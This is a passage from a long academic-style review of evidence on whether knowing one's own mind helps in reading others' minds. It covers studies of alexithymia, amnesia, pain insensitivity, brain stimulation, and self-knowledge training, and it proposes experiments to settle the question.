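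Later studies that measured performance have had mixed results. *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind* (Moraitopoulou, Pickard and colleagues, 2024) tested 184 British adolescents aged 10 to 16, 75 of them autistic. The adolescents identified emotions in faces, and 163 of them also described what was happening in animations of triangles that appeared to tease or coax each other. Those with more autistic traits did worse on both tasks. Alexithymia did not predict performance on either task after the researchers controlled for autistic traits, age and sex. For emotion recognition, the data were about 3.4 times as likely if alexithymia had no effect as if it had one.

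However, the adolescents' parents had rated their alexithymia, and parents can't observe whether a child can identify their own feelings. Parents' ratings usually correlate only weakly with children's own. Alexithymia may also not be fully developed at this age. An unplanned analysis suggested that alexithymia went with worse descriptions of the animations among non-autistic adolescents and slightly better ones among autistic adolescents, but neither association was significant after the researchers adjusted for verbal ability and family background.

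Lo Presti, Di Tella and Adenzato (2026), in *Alexithymia and Social Cognition in the General Population*, tested 163 Italian adults. Participants rated themselves on three aspects of alexithymia: difficulty identifying feelings, difficulty describing them, and "externally oriented thinking", a tendency to attend to practical matters rather than inner life. They also rated their own empathy and took three performance tests, including the film test that Carpenter and colleagues used. The table shows how strongly each aspect predicted each score, after controlling for the other two, sex and education. Asterisks mark significant results.

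| Measure | Difficulty identifying feelings | Difficulty describing feelings | Externally oriented thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sharing of others' feelings | 0.44* | −0.23* | −0.11 |
| Self-rated understanding of others' feelings | −0.05 | −0.27* | −0.33* |
| Film test | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.22* |
| Eyes test | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Recognizing emotions in video clips of faces | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

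Most of the significant results are for self-rated empathy. People who think they are bad with feelings may say so on both questionnaires, however well they read others. Difficulty identifying feelings, which is the closest of the three to poor introspection, didn't predict scores on any of the performance tests. People who reported more of this difficulty also reported sharing others' feelings more, perhaps because other people's distress easily upsets them without their knowing what they themselves are feeling.

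The one link with performance is also hard to attribute to self-knowledge. Externally oriented thinking is partly a matter of taste, and its questionnaire includes an item on whether people prefer light entertainment to psychological drama. Someone with little interest in inner life may pay less attention to a film about relationships. Together, the three aspects of alexithymia explained only 4.5% of the variation in film scores, which was not quite statistically significant. The eyes test was too unreliable in this sample (an internal consistency of 0.49) for its result to be very informative.

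Earlier work had found nearly the reverse. In 2016 Bethany Oakley, Bird and colleagues reported that low scores on the eyes test were associated with alexithymia but not autism, while low scores on the film test were associated with autism but not alexithymia. They concluded that the eyes test measures emotion recognition rather than mindreading in general. This pattern would fit Bird and Cook's hypothesis well, but Lo Presti and colleagues' results suggest that it may not hold in the general population.

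Alkan Härtwig and colleagues compared people at the two extremes of alexithymia, 24 with high scores and 26 with low ones, none of whom had a history of mental illness. Friends, partners or relatives also rated most participants, and their ratings supported the grouping. The high-alexithymia group thought they were worse at taking other people's perspectives, and they felt less concern for people in distressing photographs. But they were as good as the low-alexithymia group at choosing which of two words described how the person in the photograph felt.

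These people may have poor emotional self-knowledge but still be able to read emotions in others. If so, they are evidence against the idea that people must introspect on their own feelings to read the feelings of others. However, choosing between two words may be too easy to reveal a difficulty. The high-alexithymia group also showed more activity in several frontal brain regions during the task, which could mean that they had to work harder.

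This research depends on measuring alexithymia well. In Bagby, Zito and colleagues (2025), *Alexithymia and Impaired Mentalization*, 211 students rated their own alexithymia lower than people who knew them did, and the two sets of ratings agreed poorly. Bagby and colleagues conclude that the students lacked insight into themselves. Friends may instead underestimate how well someone knows feelings that they don't talk about. In either case, errors in the questionnaire would hide part of any real link with mindreading.

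### People who have never felt pain

People who entirely lack a kind of experience provide a different test of the self-first view, because they have none of their own to draw on when trying to understand it in others.

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born unable to feel it. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared 12 of them with people who feel pain normally. When they were told about painful events, such as injuries, the two groups gave similar ratings of how much the events would hurt. They were also about equally likely to see pain in people's faces. But when they watched films of accidents without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, the people who couldn't feel pain gave lower and more variable ratings. Among them, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire gave higher ratings.

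So people don't need to have felt pain to recognize it in others, at least when they can see a face or have learned that an injury hurts. They could have learned this from years of watching other people's reactions. Having felt pain seems to help when such evidence is missing, as simulation theory would predict. But the study gives no evidence that people who introspect their own pain more accurately are better at judging other people's.

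In 2009 Danziger's team scanned people with the same condition while they looked at pictures of others in pain. Their anterior insula responded normally, as did part of the cingulate cortex, another region that is active when people feel pain themselves. This makes the early imaging studies of alexithymia harder to interpret, because if the insula responds to others' pain in people who have never felt any, its response can't simply come from viewers reliving their own past pain.

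### People who can't remember their own lives

In 2007 Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues found that two men with severe amnesia, K.C. and M.L., did as well as healthy people on a range of mindreading tests, including stories about false beliefs and social blunders. After a motorcycle accident, K.C., a Canadian, could no longer remember a single event from his life. He therefore did this without recalling similar experiences of his own, which people often say is how they understand a friend's situation.

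This shows that people can pass these tests without recalling their own past, but not that they can pass them without self-knowledge. K.C. still knew facts about himself. When Endel Tulving asked him to describe his personality, his answers agreed well with his mother's description of him as he was after the accident. He could presumably also tell what he was thinking in the moment, which is all that Goldman's kind of simulation requires.

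The tests involved fictional characters, and memory may matter more with people we know. Jennifer Rabin and colleagues showed photographs to H.C., a woman who had had poor memory for events since early in life, and asked her to describe what the people in them might have been experiencing. She added as much detail beyond what the photographs showed as other people did when the photographs were of strangers, but less when they were of her own friends and relatives. This is most likely because she remembered less about her friends and relatives, so the result is weak evidence that we understand friends by remembering ourselves.

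### Losing a feeling and failing to recognize it

The paired emotional losses that Goldman counts as evidence for simulation can be limited to a single emotion. In 2000 Andrew Calder and colleagues described N.K., a man with damage to the insula and nearby areas on the left side of his brain. He was poor at recognizing disgust in faces and voices but could recognize other emotions. On questionnaires about his own feelings, he reported less disgust than other people, but his scores for anger and fear were normal.

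The difficulty of recognizing disgust probably doesn't explain this pattern. If disgust were the hardest emotion to recognize, brain damage in general should affect it first, but other patients have trouble mainly with fear. It's also hard to see why someone who understands others through a general theory of minds would lose only the information about disgust at the same time as they stopped feeling it.

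Simulation better explains why N.K.'s two deficits occurred together, but his case is no evidence for Goldman's introspective step, because he had lost much of the feeling of disgust, not the ability to identify it when he felt it. One brain region might also contribute to both feeling disgust and recognizing it in others, without either depending on the other. Damage to that region would then impair both.

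The best-known case involving fear is S.M., a woman who lost both amygdalae to a rare disease. She had great difficulty recognizing fear in faces, though she could describe what makes people afraid. When researchers took her to a haunted house and showed her snakes and spiders, she reacted with curiosity rather than fear.

Later findings weakened the case for simulation. In 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that S.M. hardly looked at people's eyes, which are especially important for recognizing fear. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognized fear normally, though she needed reminding each time. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues had her breathe air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating, and she panicked. So she could feel fear, and her difficulty with frightened faces came largely from where she looked.

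## Whether the two abilities share brain mechanisms

N.K.'s brain injury affected both his own disgust and his recognition of it in others, but his case couldn't show whether one depends on the other. Brain scans of healthy people can't show this either, because a region active during two tasks may serve a different function in each. Researchers can learn more by interfering with one ability and checking whether the other is impaired.

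### Overlap in brain scans

Vaccaro and Fleming (2018), in *Thinking about thinking: A coordinate-based meta-analysis*, combined 47 imaging studies in which 2,215 people judged their own decisions or memories, for example by rating their confidence. They compared the active regions with those that an automated database links to the word "mentalising", another term for mindreading. The two maps clearly overlapped in two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, but very little elsewhere. Only self-judgment involved the insula and the outer surface of the frontal lobes, and only mindreading involved the tips of the temporal lobes and the temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear.

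Most of these studies looked for activity that rises or falls with how confident people are. Only 11 examined how well people's confidence matched their performance, and those 11 pointed to no consistent region, so the overlap is weak evidence about accurate self-knowledge. The tasks also differed. People usually judged their own answers about dots or word lists, but when they judged others, they judged beliefs and intentions. Vaccaro and Fleming called for studies that give the same people matched tasks.

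Jiang, Wang and Wan (2022), in *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty*, tested both abilities in 28 people. In one task, participants judged which way a noisy cloud of dots was moving and rated how unsure they were. In the second task, they watched a stranger do the first and estimated how unsure the stranger was. The randomly moving dots stood still in the version they watched, so they could tell how hard each trial was without becoming unsure themselves. A bar showed how long the stranger took to answer.

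The researchers statistically removed the part of each rating that difficulty and response time explained, then looked for brain activity that tracked the rest. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex tracked people's own uncertainty, and activity in the nearby dorsomedial prefrontal cortex tracked the stranger's. When people estimated how unsure they had been in an earlier session, the activity was in a third region, towards the front of the brain. The anterior cingulate also tracked how unsure people were about their estimates of the stranger, so it seems to track a person's present doubt, whatever the doubt is about. This fits Nichols and Stich's idea of a mechanism that detects only one's own current states.

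However, Suzuki (2022), in *Inferences regarding oneself and others in the human brain*, points out that nobody knows what the leftover part of the ratings consists of. Participants never learned how well the stranger had done, so the leftover part of their ratings of the stranger may have been mostly guesswork.

Li, Dai and Jia (2022), in *The difference between metacognition and mindreading*, also found that different brain regions were active when 34 students predicted their own memory for word pairs and when they predicted another person's. But they measured brain activity with near-infrared light, which can't reach the medial prefrontal cortex, where overlap is most likely.

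### Why neither overlap nor separation is decisive

A scan measures blood flow in small cubes of brain, each holding a great many neurons, so two separate groups of neurons in the same cube would look like one. Even if the same neurons are active in both tasks, they may be doing something that both tasks need, such as concentrating on a hard question. Vaccaro and Fleming mention a proposal that the lower of their two shared regions helps people imagine what they would do in someone else's place. If correct, this would be evidence for simulation, but it wouldn't show that people understand others by introspecting.

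Açıl, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing*, show that a brain region can be active both when people judge themselves and when they judge others, yet its activity can differ between the two. They trained software on scans of 21 people who were judging either their own personality traits or someone else's, then tested it on 211 people from other studies. Given two scans from the same person, one from each kind of judgment, the software could tell which was which about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, are active in both kinds of judgment, but the software could also tell the scans apart using either region alone.

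Different patterns of brain activity for oneself and for others don't prove that there are two mechanisms. A calculator adds up two people's bills with the same circuits, but the circuits are in different states each time. Carruthers thinks a single faculty interprets everyone but has more evidence about oneself, so he would expect the same brain region to look different in the two cases. Scans can show where to intervene, but they leave open whether the two abilities share a mechanism.

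### Judging confidence while reading minds

If rating one's confidence uses the same mental resources as mindreading, doing both at once should make at least one worse. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020) tested this in the second and third of the three experiments in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*. The first experiment compared 25 autistic children and adolescents with 25 non-autistic ones of similar age and IQ.

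Participants in the first experiment saw two patches and chose the one with more pixels or the lighter blue. In the explicit task, they then answered "Are you confident?" Answering "yes" won 30 points if their choice was right and lost 30 if it was wrong, while "no" won or lost 10. In the implicit task, modeled on experiments with monkeys, they instead picked a triangle or a circle. The two shapes had the same payoffs as "yes" and "no", but nobody mentioned confidence.

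Both groups were equally good at judging the patches. On the explicit task, autistic participants had an average metacognitive efficiency of 0.51, compared with 1.45 for the other group. On the implicit task, autistic participants averaged 1.04 and the other group 0.60, but the difference was not significant. Scores on the two tasks were unrelated. The team had found the same pattern in autistic adults with a task that let them skip difficult trials.

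The payoffs make these scores noisy. To earn the most points, a participant should say "yes", or pick the triangle, whenever they think they are more likely to be right than wrong, which is nearly always the case with two options. A child who plays to win will therefore give few low-confidence answers, and it is hard to estimate efficiency from a handful of them in 60 trials.

The second experiment used 160 students, each of whom did one of the two tasks. Half also heard short phrases through headphones, such as "That's not what I was told", and had to say which of two words ("uneasy" or "provoked") described the speaker's state of mind. This extra task made no significant difference to how well students judged the patches or gambled, but it significantly lowered efficiency in the explicit task.

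The third experiment tested whether any distracting task would have the same effect. Two new groups of 31 people did the explicit task while judging whether each speaker was male or female. One group heard the original recordings. The other heard the sentences in a flat voice with the words in reverse order, to leave almost no state of mind to detect. Neither group's efficiency was significantly lower than that of students with no second task, and both groups had higher efficiency than students who were reading minds. Nicholson and colleagues concluded that mindreading in particular interferes with judging one's confidence.

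The published averages make this less convincing. The table gives them for the explicit task. In that task, d′ measures how well people judged the patches, and meta-d′ measures how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Second task | d′ | meta-d′ | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Speaker's state of mind | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| Speaker's gender, original recordings | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
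| Speaker's gender, reversed sentences | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

A few people with extreme scores probably pulled the mindreading group's average efficiency down to 0.02. Efficiency is each person's meta-d′ divided by their d′, so it can become extreme when d′ is close to zero, and the standard deviation was 3.98. An efficiency of 0.02 would mean that the group's confidence barely tracked whether they were right, but their average meta-d′ was 1.13, nearly as high as their d′.

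Comparing meta-d′ directly is reasonable because d′ was similar in all four groups. In this comparison, the mindreading task still clearly lowers meta-d′, but judging gender from the original recordings lowers it just as much. A simple t-test on the published figures, comparing the gender-judging group with students who had no second task, gives a p-value of about 0.001. The group with reversed sentences falls in between and does not differ significantly from the mindreading group (p of about 0.2).

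One explanation, which Nicholson and colleagues had anticipated, is that people can't help reading the mood of an emotional voice even when asked only about gender. Another is that listening to speech and answering aloud interfere with any judgment people have to put into words. That would also explain why the gambling task, which used wordless shapes, was unaffected. The researchers accept that judging mood may have been harder than judging gender. A better control would be an equally hard question about the same recordings but not about anyone's mind, such as which of two words had more syllables.

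If rating confidence and mindreading interfere with each other, mindreading might also get worse. Students picked the right word for the speaker's mood 77% of the time while rating their confidence and 79% while gambling, so there is little sign that rating confidence impaired mindreading. They may have prioritized mindreading over the other task because each correct mindreading answer earned them 30 pence.

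Even a clean result would not show which ability depends on the other. Nicholson and colleagues note that Goldman would also expect interference, because he thinks mindreading uses introspection. They rely on the autistic group to rule out his view, but he could still answer that autistic people find mindreading hard because their introspection is poor, and the three experiments provide no evidence against that.

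### Stimulating the front of the brain

Weak electrical currents through the scalp can change how a brain region works for a few minutes. Two studies from 2025 used them to alter people's judgments of themselves and see whether mindreading changed as well. Both tested mindreading with cartoons in which Jack holds a ball over one of two hats while Jill watches. After she leaves, he drops it into either that hat or the other one. Participants said where the ball was, or where Jill thought it was. The studies measured mindreading by how much more a switch of hats slowed answers about Jill than answers about the ball.

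In *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition* (2025), Kapetaniou, Moisa and colleagues stimulated the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and analyzed data from 39 people. Participants chose between a small sum today and ten Swiss francs later, then rated their confidence that they had chosen best. Such choices have no right answer, so the researchers measured how well confidence matched the strength of each person's preferences, estimated from all their choices.

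Stimulation at five cycles per second made confidence follow preferences less closely (p = 0.04). The researchers had predicted the opposite, because a weaker current had improved metacognition in their earlier work. They tested a further sample with the weaker current and again saw signs of improvement, so current strength may explain the reversal. The effect at five cycles per second also did not differ significantly from that of the intended control, stimulation at ten. The frontopolar cortex probably matters for judging one's own choices, but this experiment alone is modest evidence for it.

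Stimulation had no significant effect on mindreading. A Bayes factor favored no effect by 24 to 1, but this figure depends on how large an effect the researchers expect, and Kapetaniou and colleagues write that the data don't clearly favor the absence of an effect. Without stimulation, having to track Jill's false belief slowed people by about 6%. Stimulation increased this slowdown by an estimated 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 6 either way, so its true effect could be anything from halving the slowdown to more than doubling it.

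Kapetaniou and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.39 between metacognition and mindreading, which they take to mean that people who were better at one were worse at the other. But the mindreading score measured slowing, so a high score should mean worse mindreading. Unless the researchers reversed the scores first, the correlation suggests that people who were better at one tended to be better at the other.

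In *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, Mattes and Soutschek (2025) stimulated one of the two regions where Vaccaro and Fleming's maps overlapped. Their 35 participants judged which of two circles held more dots and rated their confidence. Stimulation made people slightly less confident overall, but no less accurate. It had no significant effect on mindreading or on metacognitive efficiency, which averaged 0.53 with stimulation and 0.44 without.

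This is a weaker test of the link than it may seem. The drop in everyone's confidence was only a change in bias, and the stimulation didn't detectably change how well people knew themselves, so there was no reason to expect mindreading to change as a result. The mindreading test may also have been too easy. In this sample, the extra slowing for Jill's false beliefs was not quite significant before considering stimulation (p = 0.06). Mattes and Soutschek add that other studies have changed mindreading by stimulating a spot further forward. They also note that they didn't check whether participants could feel when the current was on.

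With 35 to 39 people, each study had a good chance of detecting an effect on mindreading of about half a standard deviation, but would often have missed a smaller one. Together they are evidence against the idea that these two regions are essential to both abilities, but much weaker evidence against a shared faculty elsewhere in the brain. Kapetaniou and colleagues' scans showed that stimulation weakened the connection between the frontopolar cortex and a region that registers how hard a choice is. Carruthers could say that this removed some of the evidence people use to interpret themselves but left the interpreting faculty intact.

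### Dulling one's own pain

Most people think of empathy as partly feeling what someone else feels. In 2015 Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and colleagues gave some people an inert pill and told them it was a strong painkiller. These people reported less pain from electric shocks and less empathy when another person received the shocks. Their anterior insula and part of their cingulate cortex also responded less to the other person's pain. In a second experiment, naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids, removed the placebo's effect on people's own pain and restored their empathy.

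Placebo studies provide better evidence than an overlap between brain scans, because researchers reduced first-hand pain and found that empathic pain fell too. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) describe both reductions as consistent across placebo studies but consider the mechanism unclear.

The evidence is not entirely consistent. *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) compared 45 people given a placebo painkiller with 45 who were not. The placebo group put less physical effort into sparing someone else pain, but the groups did not differ significantly in self-reported empathy. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) found no sign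 that the loss of empathy is specific to the part of the body where people's own pain has been dulled, so the placebo may reduce distress in general.

Even if the effect is reliable, it concerns what people feel, not how well they know what they feel. Suppose a shock that would normally cause Nora pain of 7 out of 10 causes a 4 after she takes the pill, and she reports a 4. She feels less pain, but she knows her pain as well as before. If she then judges her brother's pain by how much it hurts her to watch him, she will underestimate it, and better introspection would only help her judge her own dulled feeling more precisely. She could adjust for the pill if she knew that it blunts her reactions, but that is a different kind of self-knowledge.

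Measures of empathy are also hard to interpret because people often rate how unpleasant they find it to watch someone in pain, which is a report about themselves. Someone can be less upset by another person's pain and still judge accurately how much it hurts, much as people born unable to feel pain gave normal pain ratings to injuries described to them.

To test whether knowing one's own pain helps in judging other people's, researchers would have to change people's knowledge of their pain without changing the pain itself. For example, they could train one group, with feedback, to tell apart slightly different levels of heat on their own skin, and give another group equal practice with shades of gray. Both groups would then watch strangers receive the heat and guess how the strangers rated it. If the first group guessed better, and the practice hadn't made the heat hurt more or less, introspection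 would be the likely reason.

### What kind of self-knowledge might be shared

The strongest candidate for a shared mechanism is the ability to state how sure one is. Across several samples, people who rate their confidence more accurately have tended to do better on some mindreading tests, and a second task that involves listening to other people's voices disrupts those ratings. Acting sensibly on one's uncertainty, by betting or skipping, shows neither connection. If there is a shared mechanism, it probably deals with thoughts such as "I'm sure" and "she's sure" rather than the signals that make a person hesitate.

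A stimulation experiment could test this more directly if it targeted a region known to be necessary for mindreading. Researchers could use Jiang and colleagues' matched tasks, in which people rate their own uncertainty and a stranger's about the same kind of dots, and score the ratings of the stranger's uncertainty against what the stranger reported. On different days, they would disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, the frontopolar cortex and an unrelated region.

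If the mindreading faculty operates in the temporoparietal junction, Carruthers should expect disrupting that region to make people worse at judging both themselves and the stranger. Nichols and Stich should expect it to affect only judgments of the stranger, and disrupting the frontopolar cortex to affect only judgments of oneself. If Goldman is right and people do this task by simulation, disruption that impairs self-judgment should also impair judgments of the stranger, but not the reverse. A betting version of the task would show whether any effect on self-judgment is limited to stated confidence.

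The experiment would need about 90 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations. It would also have to show that disrupting the temporoparietal junction makes people worse at judging the stranger, because otherwise normal confidence ratings would prove nothing.

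## Whether training people in self-knowledge improves their understanding of others

To find out what people would gain from knowing themselves better, researchers have to train them, because disrupting a brain region can only show what people lose when they know themselves less well. In *Know Thy Selves*, Böckler, Herrmann and colleagues (2017) make the boldest claim for such training, that learning to understand oneself increases the ability to understand others. Their evidence is a correlation among people who all took the same course.

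### Naming the parts of one's personality

The course belonged to the ReSource Project, a nine-month study of meditation-based training in Berlin and Leipzig. Two groups, of 80 and 81 adults, took three courses of three months each, and Böckler and colleagues analyzed the one called Perspective. It began with a three-day retreat, followed by weekly two-hour classes and daily practice at home. In one exercise, participants watched their thoughts come and go and labeled them, for example as about themselves or someone else.

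In the other exercise, participants learned to describe their personality as a set of "inner parts", an idea from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy. A part might be an inner critic, a worrier or a happy child. Everyone started with a list of six and could replace parts at any time. For ten minutes a day they practiced in pairs, usually online. A computer picked one of the speaker's parts, and the speaker described a recent event from that part's point of view. For example, a speaker might describe getting a parking ticket as the happy child would see it. The listener, who had the list, guessed which part was speaking. Then they swapped roles.

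Before and after the course, participants watched short films of people talking about events in their lives. They answered multiple-choice questions about what each person thought or intended, and their score combined speed and accuracy. Over 12 weeks they named between 6 and 23 parts, 11 on average. Among the 117 people with complete data, those who named more parts improved slightly more on the film test (a correlation of 0.19, p = 0.046). The number of negative parts, such as worriers, correlated with improvement at 0.33, compared with 0.04 for positive parts. The total number of parts did not significantly predict improvement in accuracy alone (0.09), but the number of negative parts did (0.20).

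The number of parts people name is a poor measure of how well they know themselves. Nobody knows how many parts a person has, so a list of 15 isn't necessarily more accurate than a list of 7. An imaginative person could invent new parts every week, and someone with real insight might name the right ones at the start and add none. Böckler and colleagues found that people who named more of the most negative parts also reported more negative moods on questionnaires, but this only compares one self-description with another.

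The researchers suggest that because people resist noticing painful feelings, those who named many negative parts had searched more thoroughly. If so, the count partly measures effort. The link with negative parts remained when the researchers controlled for how much participants said they had enjoyed the exercise and fitted it into their lives, but people can enjoy an exercise without working hard at it.

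Even with a better measure, the correlation would not establish causation. Participants spent half of each partner exercise guessing which part someone else was voicing, which is practice at mindreading. A hard-working participant would probably both name more parts and guess more carefully. Participants who were getting better at reading their partners may also have picked up ideas from them for parts to name in themselves.

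Böckler and colleagues add that the course may have taught people to see everyone as a mixture of parts, and so to stop expecting others to be consistent. Nichols and Stich would expect a general idea like this about minds to help people understand others. This explanation would also fit earlier research. According to Böckler and colleagues, every program that had improved mindreading directed people's attention to mental states, for example through group discussion.

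### Attending to one's own body and feelings

The other two ReSource courses are a better test of self-observation, because they didn't ask people to work out what anyone else was thinking. In the Presence course, participants focused on their breathing and on sensations in each part of the body. In the Affect course, they practiced feeling kindness towards themselves and others. They also worked in pairs, where one person described a difficult event, an event they were grateful for, and how both had felt, while the other listened in silence.

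*Differential benefits of mental training types* (Trautwein, Kanske and colleagues, 2020) compared all three courses with each other and with a group of 90 people who only took the tests. Presence improved attention and Affect increased compassion, but neither significantly improved mindreading on the film test. Mindreading improved more during Perspective than during Affect (p = 0.018), but not significantly more than with no training (p = 0.122). Compared with the untrained group, the two groups that took Perspective gained 0.31 and 0.23 standard deviations. They did not improve significantly on questions about the facts in the films, so any gain in mindreading probably didn't come only from better concentration.

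Trautwein and colleagues report "only inconsistent evidence" that the Perspective course improved mindreading. Three years earlier, Böckler and colleagues had treated the improvement as established and tried to explain it. Everyone who took Perspective had taken Presence first, so the study can't show whether Perspective works without it.

A later trial, *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* (Silveira, Godara and Singer, 2023), tested the Affect partner exercise separately. The researchers randomly assigned adults in Berlin to ten weeks of that exercise, ten weeks of solitary mindfulness or a waiting list, and analyzed data from 218 of them. Neither practice detectably affected mindreading in the same kind of film test, with estimated effects of −0.01 standard deviations for the partner exercise and 0.04 for mindfulness. The researchers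 had predicted this because neither practice involves taking another person's perspective.

People who did the partner exercise reported becoming more aware of their bodies. In both training groups, people's mood came to depend more on whether a film was sad or neutral. So the training seems to have led people to share others' feelings more without understanding their thoughts any better. However, the measure of body awareness was two questionnaire items, and people who have spent ten weeks describing bodily feelings may expect to have become more aware of them.

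Zainal and Newman (2024), in *Examining the Effects of a Brief, Fully Self-Guided Mindfulness Ecological Momentary Intervention*, studied 110 people with generalized anxiety disorder, most of them young adults. Five times a day for two weeks, an app prompted one group to notice their thoughts and how distressing they were. It prompted the other group to breathe slowly, observe their experience and let go of unhelpful judgments. To test mindreading, the researchers showed participants 21 clips of an actor and asked which emotion he was expressing.

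The group that only noticed their thoughts scored 17.8 before training, 18.0 just after it and 18.0 a month later. The mindfulness group scored 17.9, 17.9 and 19.1. The difference between the groups' gains after a month was significant but small (0.25 standard deviations). The researchers had encouraged only the mindfulness group to keep practicing, which may explain why the benefit appeared only after the prompts had stopped. Mindfulness also involves more than self-observation, and the participants may have read the actor better because they were calmer.

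The thought-noticing group came closest to practicing only self-observation, and they didn't improve. But Zainal and Newman designed the exercise as a placebo, and two weeks of brief prompts may not have taught participants much about their own minds.

### Imagining another person's view, or asking about it

People may already know themselves well enough to understand others, but not use that knowledge unless reminded. If so, telling them to put themselves in the other person's place should make them more accurate. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) surveyed 336 people in *Perspective Mistaking*, and about two thirds expected it to help.

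Eyal and colleagues then ran 25 experiments. Participants judged emotions from faces and postures, tried to tell real smiles from fake ones, and predicted the opinions and tastes of strangers or romantic partners. Overall, participants instructed to imagine being the other person were slightly less accurate than the others (by 0.23 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). Those given the instruction tended to rely less on their own point of view, but what they used instead was no more accurate.

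In several of the experiments, another group was told to base their predictions on their own responses. This made them more self-centered but not significantly less accurate. According to the formula for projection, this can happen because relying on yourself reduces accuracy only slightly when the other person is like you. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming they agreed on everything.

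The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, who had been together for an average of ten years, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some people spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view, and others spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements. The table shows how many ratings people predicted exactly and how many they thought they had. Someone guessing at random would get about three ratings right.

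| Method | Exactly right | Thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Any method they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining their partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asking about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking helped only with the statements that couples had discussed, which is unsurprising because people predict an opinion better after hearing it. Part of the benefit may also have come from partners influencing each other, since couples who discussed every statement ended up with more similar opinions.

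These experiments didn't change how well anyone knew themselves. People given no special instructions were already trying to work out what someone else thought, so the experiments show that extra imagining doesn't help, but not that imagining is unnecessary. They also suggest that the main thing people lacked was information about the other person, which introspection couldn't supply.

People also judged their own accuracy poorly. The number of predictions they thought were correct barely correlated with the number that were (0.15, not significant), and when asked directly, those who had asked about everything rated their confidence no higher than the rest did. Epley and Eyal (2019), in *Through a looking glass darkly*, conclude that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method.

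This suggests that self-knowledge could help people understand others without improving their guesses. People who could tell when they were only guessing might ask the other person more often. Researchers could test this by training people to judge how accurate their predictions about others are, then letting them choose when to ask.

### Having been through the same thing

One kind of first-person information, seeing what the other person saw, does seem to make people more accurate. In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, Zhou and colleagues (2017) had people estimate how a stranger had felt about each of 50 pictures. Some watched the stranger's face, and others looked at the pictures. According to Eyal and colleagues, those who saw the pictures were far more accurate, but people greatly overestimated how much they could learn from a face.

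This is good evidence that people can use their own reactions to understand someone else's, as simulation theory predicts. But by seeing the pictures, they also learned what the stranger was reacting to. To test whether self-knowledge also matters, researchers could have people rate each picture twice, some days apart. If people who know their own reactions better are also better at predicting strangers' reactions, those who give more consistent ratings should predict more accurately.

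Studies of past experience mostly measure how people feel about someone who is suffering, not how well they understand that person. According to Cambridge University Press, having had a similar experience increases compassion and concern. In a study described in *Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy*, people listened to a conversation between a rape victim and her therapist, and those who had been abused themselves felt more empathy for her.

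Even the effect on concern is inconsistent. In *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors*, 45 people who had lost a close relative reported less distress at other people's suffering than 13 people who hadn't, but they did not report more concern.

None of these results shows that experience makes people more accurate. A woman who found her own divorce devastating may feel deeply for a divorcing friend but fail to notice that the friend is relieved. Shared experience may not be necessary either. *Social Understanding beyond the Familiar* (2023) reports that differences in how well people can see don't impede empathy or mindreading between them. Briefly imitating someone's experience can also mislead. Eyal and colleagues give the example of a sighted person who walks around a room in a blindfold to learn what lifelong blindness is like.

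### What a decisive trial would need

A decisive trial would have to train self-knowledge separately from mindreading and confirm with an objective measure that self-knowledge had improved. The ReSource courses and the two later trials had no such measure, so when mindreading didn't improve, it may have been because self-knowledge hadn't either.

Researchers can check one kind of self-knowledge, how well people predict their own responses. Participants could predict how funny they would find a film clip, whether they would accept an unfair offer of money, and how long they would persist with a dull puzzle. Some days later, they would do these things and see how far off their predictions were. (Researchers have trained language models to predict their own answers in a similar way.) After several weeks of practice, participants would make predictions about new situations. Close friends would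 also predict the participants' responses, to show whether participants had learned anything about themselves that an observer couldn't.

The trial would randomly assign people to one of three kinds of practice, with the same hours and the same amount of feedback:

- predicting their own responses
- predicting strangers' responses to the same situations
- predicting something equally difficult that has nothing to do with minds, such as house prices

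Everyone would then predict how new strangers had responded and take the film test from the ReSource Project. The group that practiced on strangers would show whether these tests can detect any improvement. If Carruthers or Gopnik is right, that group might also get better at predicting themselves.

Practice at predicting oneself could improve understanding of others just by teaching general lessons about people. Someone who learns that they give up on dull puzzles sooner than they expected may conclude that everybody does. Such a lesson should help about equally with all strangers. If people instead benefit from knowing themselves better and assuming others are like them, they should improve most with strangers who respond as they do, and might even get worse with those who don't. To tell these explanations apart, researchers should include both kinds of stranger, chosen by the responses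 those strangers gave in advance.

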